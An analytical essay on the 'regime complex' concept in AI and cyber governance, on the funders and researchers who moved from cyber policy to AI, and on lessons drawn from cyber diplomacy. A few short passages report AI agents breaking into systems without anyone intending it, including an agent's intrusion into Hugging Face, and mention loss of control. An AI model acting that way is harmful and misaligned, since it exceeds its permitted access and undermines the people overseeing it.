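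## The regime complex: a map of overlapping institutions, drawn for cyberspace and reused for AI

Separate bodies write the internet's standards, negotiate norms on state hacking and coordinate reports of software flaws, and none of them is in charge of the others. Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex. Since 2020 researchers have used the idea to describe AI governance, often presenting it as an alternative to a single global agency. They took it mainly from general theory and work on climate policy, and much less from work on cyberspace.

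### From seeds to the climate

A regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and procedures that govern one issue in international affairs. Scholars used to study mostly one regime at a time, each built around a main treaty. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, argued that this approach didn't work for seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes, because five regimes dealt with them at once. These were a convention on plant breeders' rights, agreements made at the UN's food agency, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property, and the Convention on Biological Diversity. The paper defined a regime complex as a set of partially overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy between them.

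Suppose a company breeds a valuable crop from a wild plant it found in Ethiopia. The trade rules require governments to protect intellectual property, which helps the company. The biodiversity convention promotes sharing the profits with Ethiopia. Governments can often satisfy both, but if the two clash, no higher rule settles which comes first.

Raustiala and Victor offered four conjectures, rather than a full theory, about what would happen in a regime complex. Existing rules would limit what negotiators could agree on next. Governments would take each issue to the forum that suited them best, a practice known as forum shopping. Rules made in different forums would contradict each other. Negotiators would therefore write broad rules and leave governments to work out the details in practice.

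Robert Keohane and Victor then applied the concept to global warming in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), a working paper that became a journal article in 2011. They placed regime complexes on a scale between a single integrated regime and a set of unconnected arrangements, and gave three reasons why climate policy had ended up in the middle. Climate policy covers many different problems, which need different solutions. Governments with divergent interests didn't expect a comprehensive deal to be worth the concessions, although leading states still wanted some links between issues. And governments that had already invested in one institution resisted changing it.

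Keohane and Victor thought a regime complex could adapt better than any comprehensive regime that governments were likely to accept. But they warned that scattered institutions could produce chaos and gridlock, and they proposed six criteria for judging regime complexes: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, clear rules, durability and scientific quality. The climate arrangements of the time ranked low on all six. Later writers have sometimes repeated the praise for flexibility without mentioning the low rankings.

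### Nye's map of cyberspace

Nye took the idea from climate policy. In his 2014 paper, he quotes Keohane and Victor on flexibility and thanks Keohane for comments. He and Keohane had written together about international regimes since the 1970s.

Nye drew cyber governance as an oval containing about twenty groups of institutions and activities. They include the UN Charter, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, computer emergency response teams and internet companies' decisions about routing. Some of the organisations at the edge, such as the World Trade Organization, get their power from outside cyber governance but still affect what happens online. Nye called the map "deliberately incomplete" and many of its labels arbitrary.

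He separated a fairly coherent core from the rest. The core consists of domain names and technical standards. Around it, the institutions are only loosely linked. Nye compared seven issues on four dimensions:

- fabric, which is "tight" where states are in control and "loose" where companies and other private actors matter most;
- depth, meaning whether the rules fit together under some overarching set of principles;
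- breadth, meaning how many states and other actors have accepted them;
- compliance, meaning how widely people follow the rules in practice.

| Issue | Fabric | Depth | Breadth | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | Loose | High | High | High |
| Control of content | Loose | Low | Low | Low |
| Human rights | Loose | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Crime | Mixed | High | Medium | Mixed |
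| Privacy | Mixed | Medium | Low | Mixed |
| Espionage | Mixed | Low | Low | Low |
| War and sabotage | Tight | Medium | Low | Low |

The ratings are Nye's own judgements and don't always match his text, which describes compliance with the rules on war as mixed. Still, in the first row, private actors dominate the issue with the most coherent and best-observed rules, so governance can work without states in control. Private control isn't enough by itself, since the fabric is just as loose for content and human rights, where compliance is low.

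Nye used the map to argue that the world did not have to choose between the UN and multistakeholder governance. ICANN has little to do with war or espionage, so a victory for either side there would leave most of cyber governance unchanged. Alliances also change with the issue. The United States and Europe stood together at the 2012 Dubai conference but disagreed about privacy. Because the institutions are loosely linked, governments can cooperate on one issue while they argue about another, as China and the United States did when they traded online despite their differences over censorship. Nye therefore thought a treaty for all of cyberspace could be counterproductive, although one limited to the technical core might make sense.

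The map of overlapping institutions is a good argument against the idea that one institution could run everything. It is less help with a particular dispute. Governments in Dubai, for example, could not have used it to decide whether the UN's telecoms agency should have a larger role in the internet.

### How the concept reached AI

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) was the first paper to apply the concept to AI in detail. In it, Cihon, Maas and Kemp, of Oxford, Copenhagen and Cambridge, asked what the history of other international institutions implied for AI. Two of the three researchers belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Cihon had written the 2019 report on AI standards. They cited Nye only for the example of the internet, whose governance they called "diffuse". Their definition of a regime complex came from general theory and requires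 at least three regimes with overlapping members and potentially problematic interactions.

Cihon and colleagues found that a central body for AI would have more power and be cheaper to take part in, but would be slow to set up. In the 1947 trade talks, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Once set up, a central body might also fail to adapt. They concluded that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, and that for the time being researchers should monitor whether the existing institutions were organising themselves.

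*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. No central institution was in charge of them, and Tallberg and colleagues thought "regime complex" was the best description.

Two papers in 2024 recommended a regime complex for AI rather than only describing one. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, but Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the search for a single solution had faded within a year. They expected several groups of countries to build scientific understanding, set standards, share AI's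 benefits and protect collective security. Two months later, Roberts, Hine and colleagues argued in *Global AI governance* (2024) for strengthening the existing "weak" regime complex instead of creating a central body.

| Work | Where the concept came from | How it used cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| Cihon and colleagues, 2020 | General theory | An example of diffuse governance, citing Nye |
| Tallberg and colleagues, 2023 | General theory, including the work on seeds and climate | The internet as a passing example, without citing Nye |
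| Klein and Patrick, 2024 | General theory, with climate as the main example | A warning, citing Nye |
| Roberts and colleagues, 2024 | Climate policy and earlier work on AI | Not as a model, and without citing Nye |

Researchers in cyber governance and AI governance thus both took the concept from the same earlier research, and Nye's paper had at most a minor influence on its use for AI. By 2025 the concept had become a standard part of the AI governance debate. Hatz mentions a regime complex as the likely alternative to a nuclear-style agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, presents strengthening the regime complex as the option favoured by researchers who think formal agreements are out of reach for now.

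### Two readings of cyberspace

Klein and Patrick call cyberspace a "cautionary tale" of how disputes between major powers can fragment global governance. They point to the different approaches of the United States, the EU and China to the internet, and to increasingly contentious leadership elections at the UN's telecoms agency. In a footnote to this warning they cite Nye, who had used the concept of a regime complex to argue that fears of fragmentation were overstated.

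Nye's table supports both readings. He was mainly reassuring people who feared that the internet would break into separate networks, and the technical core has held together. Klein and Patrick were concerned with whether major powers could agree on rules, and outside that core those powers mostly had not agreed.

Milton Mueller argues that AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root zone. A map of AI governance drawn like Nye's oval would therefore have nothing at its center. Protocols that let AI agents work together may eventually supply a small core, but that core would not settle disputes over security.

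Roberts and colleagues preferred to learn from climate policy. After governments failed to agree on a comprehensive deal in Copenhagen in 2009, local governments, companies and smaller groups of countries took on a larger role. Roberts and colleagues admit that AI involves more competition between states and deeper disagreements about values. Climate policy also differs because a city that cuts its emissions helps a little even if others do nothing, since a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A country that restrains one AI developer may achieve much less if another builds the same system elsewhere.

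### The countries in every club and the countries in none

A regime complex lets each institution choose its members, which Klein and Patrick count as an advantage. A small group can move faster, and a forum on technical safety can admit companies that a military one would exclude. But some countries may not get into any group.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI, with 39 members from 33 countries according to the UN. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. Of the 75 countries that belonged to at least one, 44 belonged to only one or two. Draft slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, name the seven countries in every initiative as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States.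 China could not have belonged to all seven initiatives, because one was a statement by the G7's own ministers.

The method also affects how many countries are counted as not taking part. The advisory body left out two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of UNESCO's member states had adopted. It also didn't count countries as taking part just because they belonged to the EU or the African Union, both of which have seats in the G20. A broader count would have left far fewer than 118 countries outside.

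But the map might also have exaggerated the institutions' influence. Roberts and colleagues report that by March 2023 fewer than a quarter of the states that had adopted UNESCO's recommendation were working with UNESCO on tools to implement it. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which an agreement can usually have many members or demanding rules, but not both.

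The UN has since given the excluded countries a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first meeting, in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries. Only 75 countries had belonged to any of the seven initiatives, so roughly 88 or more of the delegations must have come from the 118 that had belonged to none. These countries can now take part in the discussion, but they still have no vote on what the G7 or the leading developers do.

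Some of those allowed into a forum may also lack the staff to attend. Suppose a forum meets four times a year and each meeting takes a diplomat two weeks, including preparation. Seven such forums would need 56 weeks of work a year, more than one person can do. A large foreign ministry could easily spare the staff, but a small one might have nobody else to send. Charities have the same problem, and Roberts and colleagues accept it as a drawback of the decentralised approach they favour.

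### Forum shopping and gaps

Powerful countries can also benefit from having several forums to choose from. Cihon and colleagues recount that rich countries, which wanted stronger international protection for patents and copyrights, resisted a UN trade body where developing countries were arguing for their own interests. The rich countries promoted the World Intellectual Property Organization instead, and later moved the subject to the World Trade Organization. Companies can similarly choose among forums for AI standards, since ISO, the IEC, the IEEE and the ITU all write them.

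Forum shopping sometimes helps. Campaigners for a ban on landmines left a slow UN process and got their treaty elsewhere, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Whether switching forums helps depends on who switches and why, so counting forums can't show whether the system is working.

Having many institutions can still leave some problems uncovered, and their rules can conflict. For years, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of HFCs, which spare the ozone but warm the climate, until governments amended it. Gaps in AI governance may be harder to notice because governments can endorse the same word while disagreeing about what it requires. Roberts and colleagues observe that all G20 members endorse "fairness" in AI, including China, which permits software that recognises people's ethnicity.

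### Description and explanation

The most serious doubt about the concept is whether it explains anything. Tallberg and colleagues wrote that research on global AI governance had mostly described it and largely failed to explain it. The same is partly true of Nye's paper. He argues that domain names have a strong regime and espionage doesn't because states build institutions where they expect to gain from cooperating. This is an older theory, and he could have applied it without the map.

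Raustiala and Victor's conjectures do somewhat better, because they concern what happens once several institutions exist. Forum shopping, for example, reasonably describes how Russia and the United States came to sponsor rival UN cyber talks in 2018. A theory of interests would explain the two governments' disagreement but not why it led to two sets of talks.

The concept can also cover too much. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that it suits commercial AI, where standards bodies, regulators and company ethics boards overlap, but rejects it for strategic AI. It argues that NATO's and China's military programmes are rivals with opposed aims, not institutions governing a shared problem. This argument is right about the programmes, but goes too far if it means that no institutions deal with military AI, since countries and companies have taken part in summits and UN talks on the subject. Nye's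 row for espionage raises the same difficulty, because an issue with few rules, few participants and little compliance may not have a regime at all.

Klein and Patrick's version at least led to forecasts that later events could test. They expected a scientific body to come first because its job was the least political of the four, and the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. They thought agreement on security would be hardest. They also warned that China might respond to Western groups with rival ones. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats as an emerging part of the AI regime complex. Whether it rivals or supplements the UN's work will depend on who joins and what it does.

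Cihon and colleagues had suggested judging such changes by using surveys and analysis of official texts to find out whether institutions contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. There is some evidence of coordination. The G7's work on AI drew on that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in 2024 the OECD joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI, one of the newer bodies. The evidence that institutions fill gaps is weaker. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues noted that no international law clearly covered machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The institutions created since then have brought more countries into the discussion, but none can set binding limits on building such a machine.

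## People and institutes that moved from cyber policy to AI

Footnotes show that AI researchers took the idea of a regime complex mainly from work on seeds and the climate. Careers and grants show far more links with cyber policy, but they are weaker evidence of where ideas came from, because a researcher who changes subject may not bring old ideas along.

### Hewlett's ten years in cyber policy

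The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, ran its Cyber Initiative from 2014 to 2023. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), which the foundation commissioned, puts total spending at $163.6 million, including 344 grants. Few people at the time knew both technology and policy, and Hewlett wanted to build a field of experts who did. It defined cyber policy broadly to include internet governance, encryption and privacy as well as computer security.

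Hewlett's first large grants went to universities. MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley received $15 million each, together more than a quarter of the initiative's spending. After 2017 Hewlett made larger and longer grants to fewer think tanks. Its "anchor" think tanks included the Carnegie Endowment, the CyberPeace Institute and CSET, the Georgetown centre that later wrote a retrospective on GPT-2.

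Grantees told evaluators that their grants had helped create think tanks that could hire people to study subjects such as AI, and that some of those people later took government jobs. The Hewlett Foundation's *Navigating the future* (2024) reports that by spring 2024 AI was one of two subjects that dominated Verify, a yearly gathering of journalists and security specialists.

The grantees may have moved to AI as much for funding as for ideas. Informing Change found that demand for graduates in cyber policy was still low, and could not say whether the think tanks would survive Hewlett's departure. Hewlett left at the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT made AI a priority for governments and donors. A cyber institute looking for new funders had good reason to write about AI, even if it thought cyber norms offered few lessons for governing it.

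In July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a programme on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing that aims to spend $100 million by 2031, a slightly higher yearly rate than the Cyber Initiative's. Eli Sugarman, a former director of the Cyber Initiative, is leading the programme's first phase. Between the two roles, he worked on online safety at Meta's Oversight Board and on AI at the Special Competitive Studies Project (Hewlett Foundation, *Eli Sugarman*). The foundation says the programme builds on the Cyber Initiative and on the foundation's earlier work on nuclear security. One of the programme's three priorities is to help governments develop rules and norms for new technologies.

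It is uncertain how much credit Hewlett deserves. *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, written by the Hewlett Foundation's staff, concludes that their grants both created interest in cyber policy and benefited from interest that was growing anyway. The evaluators mostly interviewed Hewlett's staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders, few of whom had reason to play down the programme.

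### Institutes that kept both subjects

Berkeley used its cybersecurity grant to set up the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), which soon began working on AI. Jessica Cussins Newman led its AI Security Initiative, according to her OECD profile, *Jessica Cussins*. She was also an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute helped fund the AI Policy Hub, which CLTC and another Berkeley programme launched in 2022. The hub has had 18 graduate fellows in three cohorts, according to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*.

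Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center had served on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which proposed protecting the internet's "public core". In 2023 she joined the UN's advisory body on AI. That December she published "The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation" in *Foreign Affairs*, so experience in cyber diplomacy didn't necessarily make people eager to pursue similar diplomacy on AI.

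The Carnegie Endowment's technology programme worked on cyber policy and AI at the same time, so it is a poor example of a move from one to the other. In *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*, Kavanagh (2019) looked for common themes in the governance of several new technologies. Six months later, Carnegie published a study of the many forums then negotiating or promoting cyber norms.

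UNIDIR and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies have the most direct institutional links between cyber policy and AI. UNIDIR's security and technology programme, under Giacomo Persi Paoli, covers both subjects and produced the 2026 study on translating cyber norms to military AI. The Hague centre ran the secretariats of the commissions on cyberspace and on military AI (GC REAIM). GC REAIM also drew on people concerned with existential risk. Its commissioners include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Its expert advisers included Persi Paoli and Matthijs Maas, one of the three researchers who wrote in 2020 about a regime complex for AI.

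The commission's chair, Byung-se Yun, wrote in his foreword that "Humanity must learn to govern AI before AI governs humanity." Russell's membership in the commission is not enough to show that he influenced this view, because politicians and executives around the world were saying similar things by 2025.

### Microsoft's policy staff

Microsoft's Brad Smith, who called for a Digital Geneva Convention in 2017, has since taken up AI governance. In *Global governance* (2024), he and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, presented a book of lessons for AI from other fields of international governance. After the book's first edition came out in May 2024, Microsoft held or joined more than a dozen discussions of it, where some participants complained that policy had got ahead of the science.

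Microsoft's cyber diplomats have also expanded their work to include AI. The company's *Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy* lists the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which now has more than 160 signatories, alongside the Frontier Model Forum and a roundtable on AI, security and ethics that Microsoft launched with UNIDIR. Microsoft was a founding donor of the CyberPeace Institute and has supported the Paris Peace Forum since 2018.

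Microsoft's move from cyber policy to AI differs from that of a scholar who changes jobs. The company applied the same methods to AI, such as funding independent institutes and convening governments, and it sells the products that any resulting rules would cover.

### The other founding group

Many of the first AI governance researchers had never worked on cyber policy. They came from research on existential risks (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Dafoe's group belonged to Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Its main funder in the United States was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

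The two groups came together at the Oxford workshop that led to the 2018 report on malicious use, and then more permanently at CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a $55 million grant in January 2019 to launch the centre. The grant was a third of what Hewlett spent on cyber policy in ten years.

CSET's founding staff came from both AI and cyber policy. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Dafoe's group. Michael Sulmeyer had run Harvard's Cyber Security Project and planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Ben Buchanan had written about hacking by states. The director, Jason Matheny, came from the research arm of American intelligence, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively.

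Hewlett's funding followed that November, when CSET (2019) announced a $2 million grant for CyberAI, a project led by Buchanan. The two funders' grant records show that their grants differed in size.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | Launching CSET |
| November 2019 | Hewlett | $2 million | CyberAI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8 million | General support |
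| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38.9 million | General support |
| March 2022 | Hewlett | $3 million | CyberAI |
| October 2024 | Hewlett | $275,000 | General support |

On these figures, Open Philanthropy gave the centre about 19 times as much as Hewlett did. Hewlett counted the centre among its anchor institutions in cyber policy, but the centre depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, which was worried about advanced AI.

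Open Philanthropy thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and unintended effects, such as an arms race or a panicked first strike. It believed that security officials focused too much on staying ahead of rivals, which would not prevent these risks. Hewlett's grant was for research on how automation would change hacking and defence against it. But CyberAI's questions also included accidental damage, escalation and stability between states, so the two programmes overlapped and can't be divided simply into one on misuse and one on loss of control.

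The division was sharper at the Paris Peace Forum. Its 2025 report on AI and cyber policy covered only the "adversarial use" of AI, not malfunctions. The report took its categories from the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats loss of control as a malfunction, so it left out the existential-risk group's central concern. Many contributors worked for companies that sell protection against adversaries, which may explain the focus. The scope also excluded failures for which a developer such as Microsoft, one of the report's funders, might be to blame, though nothing indicates that Microsoft asked for this. The accidental break-ins by AI models in 2026 did not fit neatly under either adversarial use or loss of control.

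The groups cite each other, but unevenly. Dafoe's agenda mentions cyber norms in one footnote. Klein and Patrick's Carnegie Endowment paper on a regime complex for AI, which Hewlett helped fund, cites Nye on cyberspace as well as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Dan Hendrycks on catastrophic risks and a Google DeepMind paper on institutions. It lists superintelligence last among twelve concerns about AI, and its model for handling existential risk is the international effort to detect asteroids rather than anything from cyber policy. The Paris Peace Forum cites Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the safety report. These few texts show that each side knew of the other's work, but measuring how often each used it would require a count across both literatures.

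### What a shared name can prove

If someone worked in both fields, that proves the fields were in contact. To show that cyber policy influenced AI governance, a researcher also needs a text that cites the earlier work or names it as a model, and some reason to think the result would have been different without that work.

Staff lists can also mislead by what they leave out. Suppose 200 people work on AI governance and 20 came from cyber policy. Someone who starts with the staff pages of cyber institutes will find those 20 and few of the other 180, and conclude that AI governance is an offshoot of cyber policy.

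When the same few people work across several organisations, their view can also look more widely held than it is. Charlotte Lindsey Curtet, a lead author of the Paris Peace Forum's report, advised both the forum and the Hague centre. The contributors included Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, Nicholas Butts of Microsoft, a researcher from CSET and two from CLTC. One of the CLTC researchers, Krystal Jackson, had also worked for the Frontier Model Forum and now directs AI security at another contributor, the Institute for Security and Technology (Institute for Security and Technology, *Krystal Jackson*). If all these organisations recommend learning from cyber policy, they may have reached that view together in the five workshops behind the report.

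Even so, the Paris Peace Forum's report is a clear case of cyber policy work carrying over to AI. Its introduction says that the report draws on two decades of international cyber policy and examines how the lessons can serve as a blueprint for cooperation on AI. The forum produced it through the Paris Call, the 2018 declaration on cyberspace. Two contributors, Frédérick Douzet and Christopher Painter, had been members of the cyberspace commission. Michael Schmitt's manual on AI in warfare is also a clear case, since his co-director has said that the Tallinn manuals inspired it.

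Buchanan's career is weaker evidence of cyber policy's influence on AI policy than it first appears. He co-wrote the 2014 article on attribution and two books on state hacking, then ran CyberAI. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* records that he worked in the Biden White House for all four years, including as special advisor for AI. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* introduces his account of those years with computing power and the early decision to restrict chip exports. Governments had restricted exports of military technology long before anyone studied cyberattacks. His earlier work may have shaped how he saw competition with China, but the policy alone doesn't show that it did.

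Joseph Nye is only assumed to have carried his cyber work over to AI. He mapped cyber governance and was a commissioner on both the Global Commission on Internet Governance and the later one on cyberspace. In *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?*, Nye (2018) advised governments to work in several forums at once and not rely too heavily on any one institution. Klein and Patrick later proposed a similar approach for AI. A reader might therefore expect Nye's writing on AI to build on his earlier work.

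Joseph Nye spent years promoting cyber norms, but he mostly didn't carry that work over into his writing on AI. In 2024 he wrote about AI after a meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of officials and academics that he co-chaired. His Arab News article, *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*, mentions that AI could strengthen or weaken cybersecurity, but it does not mention cyber norms. He cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the 1978 agreement to limit nuclear exports as precedents instead.

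In a 2017 paper, Nye recalled that he had also compared how states were learning about cybersecurity with how they had learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons. His advice on AI resembles his advice on cyberspace in some ways, for instance in expecting diplomacy to lag behind technology, so these similarities may come from the nuclear case.

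## What the record of cyber diplomacy led people to expect of AI diplomacy

Nye drew mainly on nuclear history when he wrote about AI, but others in cyber policy based their forecasts on their own field. Governments had agreed on cyber norms and kept talking through several crises, yet attacks continued and the UN could not punish them. Optimists could cite this record to predict that AI diplomacy would produce useful agreements, and pessimists could cite it to predict that those agreements would change very little.

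### "A perception of mixed results"

Smith and Crampton trace Microsoft's 2024 book on global governance to a one-day workshop at the company's headquarters in October 2023. Microsoft invited experts on the institutions that govern civil aviation, nuclear energy, particle physics, climate science and finance. These experts wrote most of the book's chapters, none of which is about cybersecurity.

The Paris Peace Forum quotes a remark from Microsoft's book that some participants thought cybersecurity was worth considering, given the efforts to govern it "and a perception of mixed results". Microsoft did not test whether that perception was accurate.

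In the book, Smith and Crampton expected overlapping formal and informal bodies, rather than treaties, to govern AI. They thought treaties had a better chance at the end of the Second World War, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, than they do now. They also thought it more useful to ask which jobs needed doing than to look for the best institution to copy, and they listed four: managing global risks, setting common standards, building scientific consensus and widening access to AI.

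### The Paris Peace Forum's assessment

The Paris Peace Forum published its study in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The study described cyber policy as a closer comparison for AI than aviation, chemicals or nuclear power, because both AI and cyberspace change quickly and rest on similar layers of infrastructure, logic and information. It listed four achievements of cyber diplomacy.

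| Achievement of cyber policy | Examples | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus-based forums built trust | UN expert and working groups; the Budapest Convention's 76 parties | Study why states agreed, and build a scientific consensus on risks |
| States accepted that international law applies | UN reports; about 30 national positions | Reaffirm the law and work out how it applies |
| Companies, academics and civil society gained a larger role | The Internet Governance Forum; contributions to UN talks | Bring AI safety institutes and their partners into talks between governments |
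| Smaller groups cooperated on practical problems | The 68-member Counter Ransomware Initiative; more than 800 Interpol reports to police since 2017 | Build networks to detect and respond to AI misuse |

UN negotiations took years, which favoured countries that could afford to keep sending experts. Governments also struggled to decide which threats mattered most, and the forum feared that excitement about AI would distract them from ransomware and fraud, which were more common. Rules and standards multiplied without shared definitions. States that broke the norms faced few consequences. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an independent accountability mechanism in 2023, but the forum still listed enforcement as a gap two years later.

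Most of the evidence for the achievements measures activity. The more than 800 Interpol reports show that police received information, but not that crime fell. The third achievement is also partly a difficulty, since the forum concedes that states still treated outsiders as observers at the UN and that some states resisted their presence.

The study contains two forecasts that later events can test. It found that governments talk more easily about how people use a technology than about controlling innovation. Its experts also doubted that AI would change the basic nature of cyber risk in the short term. They expected faster and more frequent attacks by a wider range of people, but with much the same aims, targets and damage. The forum therefore proposed that governments first check whether existing cyber rules cover a new AI risk, and write new rules only where they don't. For example, cybercrime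 law already covers a criminal who uses AI to write an email that steals passwords.

A separate, less reassuring passage warned that AI agents might cause harm that nobody intended and that investigators would struggle to trace. Seventeen months later, an agent broke into Hugging Face, which bore out the warning about unintended harm, though the experts may still have been right about the kinds of damage.

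### What the survey respondents chose

The forum also surveyed the community around the Paris Call, the 2018 declaration on cyberspace. Over four weeks in January and February 2025, it collected 50 responses from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. The government respondents were mainly diplomats.

The most popular lesson from cyber policy, with a score of 34, was that treaties and frameworks help countries harmonise their laws and work together. The second, with 31, was that distrust and uneven participation had hampered multilateral talks, so future ones should be more inclusive and transparent. Three other lessons scored between 6 and 16: that governments can close gaps by updating existing frameworks, that severe AI risks need strong international regulation, and that meaningful progress is hard to achieve in multilateral forums. The five scores add up to 100, so they are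 probably percentages of all the choices made. If so, the most pessimistic lesson received at most 16% of the choices.

The respondents had seen cyber diplomacy produce mixed results and mostly concluded that governments should try again with better procedures. But they came from a community formed around a call for international cooperation, and people who had given up on cyber diplomacy had less reason to answer. A third described their knowledge of AI as basic. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and this one was not random, so the gap between 34 and 31 is too small to interpret. The survey is reasonable evidence of how some practitioners interpret their own experience, but it can't show whether they are right.

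### Nye's two decades

In a 2017 paper on cyber norms, Nye used nuclear arms control as a rough timetable for cooperation. States had taken about two decades to reach their first agreements limiting nuclear conflict. The American plan for international control failed in 1946. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons in 1972. Nye dated the cyber problem from the late 1990s, when economies and armed forces began to depend on the internet, so states had faced it for about two decades when he wrote.

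The pattern rests on two cases, and the length of the second depends on the starting date. If Nye had counted from the internet's beginnings in the 1970s, the cyberspace case would span about four decades. His reason for choosing the later date is sensible, but there are equally good reasons to choose another. He also warned that nobody can measure how quickly norms develop, and that progress on them can reverse when relations between states worsen.

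By the same reasoning, the two decades for AI might begin in late 2022, when ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a mass public, and end in 2042. But in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham warns that AI development might soon involve little or no human participation, and that AI might then improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or control. If he is even roughly right, a first serious agreement in 2042 would come far too late.

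Nye's history also includes a more hopeful example. In 1954 and 1955 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower that defending positions in Vietnam and near Taiwan would require nuclear weapons. Eisenhower refused, partly because he feared unintended consequences, and over time such caution grew into a norm against using them. Restraint began within ten years of Hiroshima, well before any treaty. But Eisenhower had seen the effects of the weapon he was deciding whether to use, while a government deciding whether to let a company train a more capable model has much less evidence about the effects, and companies may not seek permission.

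The two decades also included the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which frightened both superpowers into negotiating seriously. Waiting for a similar crisis is a poor plan for AI, because a warning that does so little damage may not come.

### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

The best evidence that cyber diplomacy could move faster comes from dealings between the United States and China in 2015. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. In April, President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. At the end of August, weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit, American newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese firms. China sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks.

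On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise covered only theft for commercial advantage, so both countries could keep spying for military and political purposes. A government would break it by copying the design of a passenger jet for a state-owned manufacturer, but not by copying the design of a fighter for its air force.

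The governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and officials would have a hotline for urgent problems. The ministers met three times before Obama left office. Nye notes that the G20 took up the commitment on commercial espionage and that China did the same in talks with several other states, so an agreement between two countries became a wider norm within months.

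In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it suspected of being based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. Its study covered 262 break-ins by 72 groups. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord can't have started it.

FireEye gave several reasons for the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped military hackers from stealing secrets on the side for private clients. Mandiant's exposure of APT1 in 2013 and the American charges against Chinese officers in 2014 had made careless hacking more embarrassing. Some of the work probably passed to more skilled groups, whose break-ins FireEye was less likely to notice. These explanations could all be true, and the accord may have reinforced a change that suited Xi anyway.

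The improvement did not last. In October 2017 the two governments reaffirmed the promise at a new dialogue under President Trump, but relations soon deteriorated into a trade war. In November 2018 a senior official of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the accord allowed. The following month American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with hacking companies that managed other firms' computers and stealing those firms' data. China denied the accusations.

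For perhaps two years, the accord matched what both governments wanted to do. The United States could make a credible threat, China had its own reasons to restrain its hackers, and private firms could count the break-ins they found.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI between the two countries produced less. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement and set no date for another round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. That agreement was more specific, but it covered only one use of AI.

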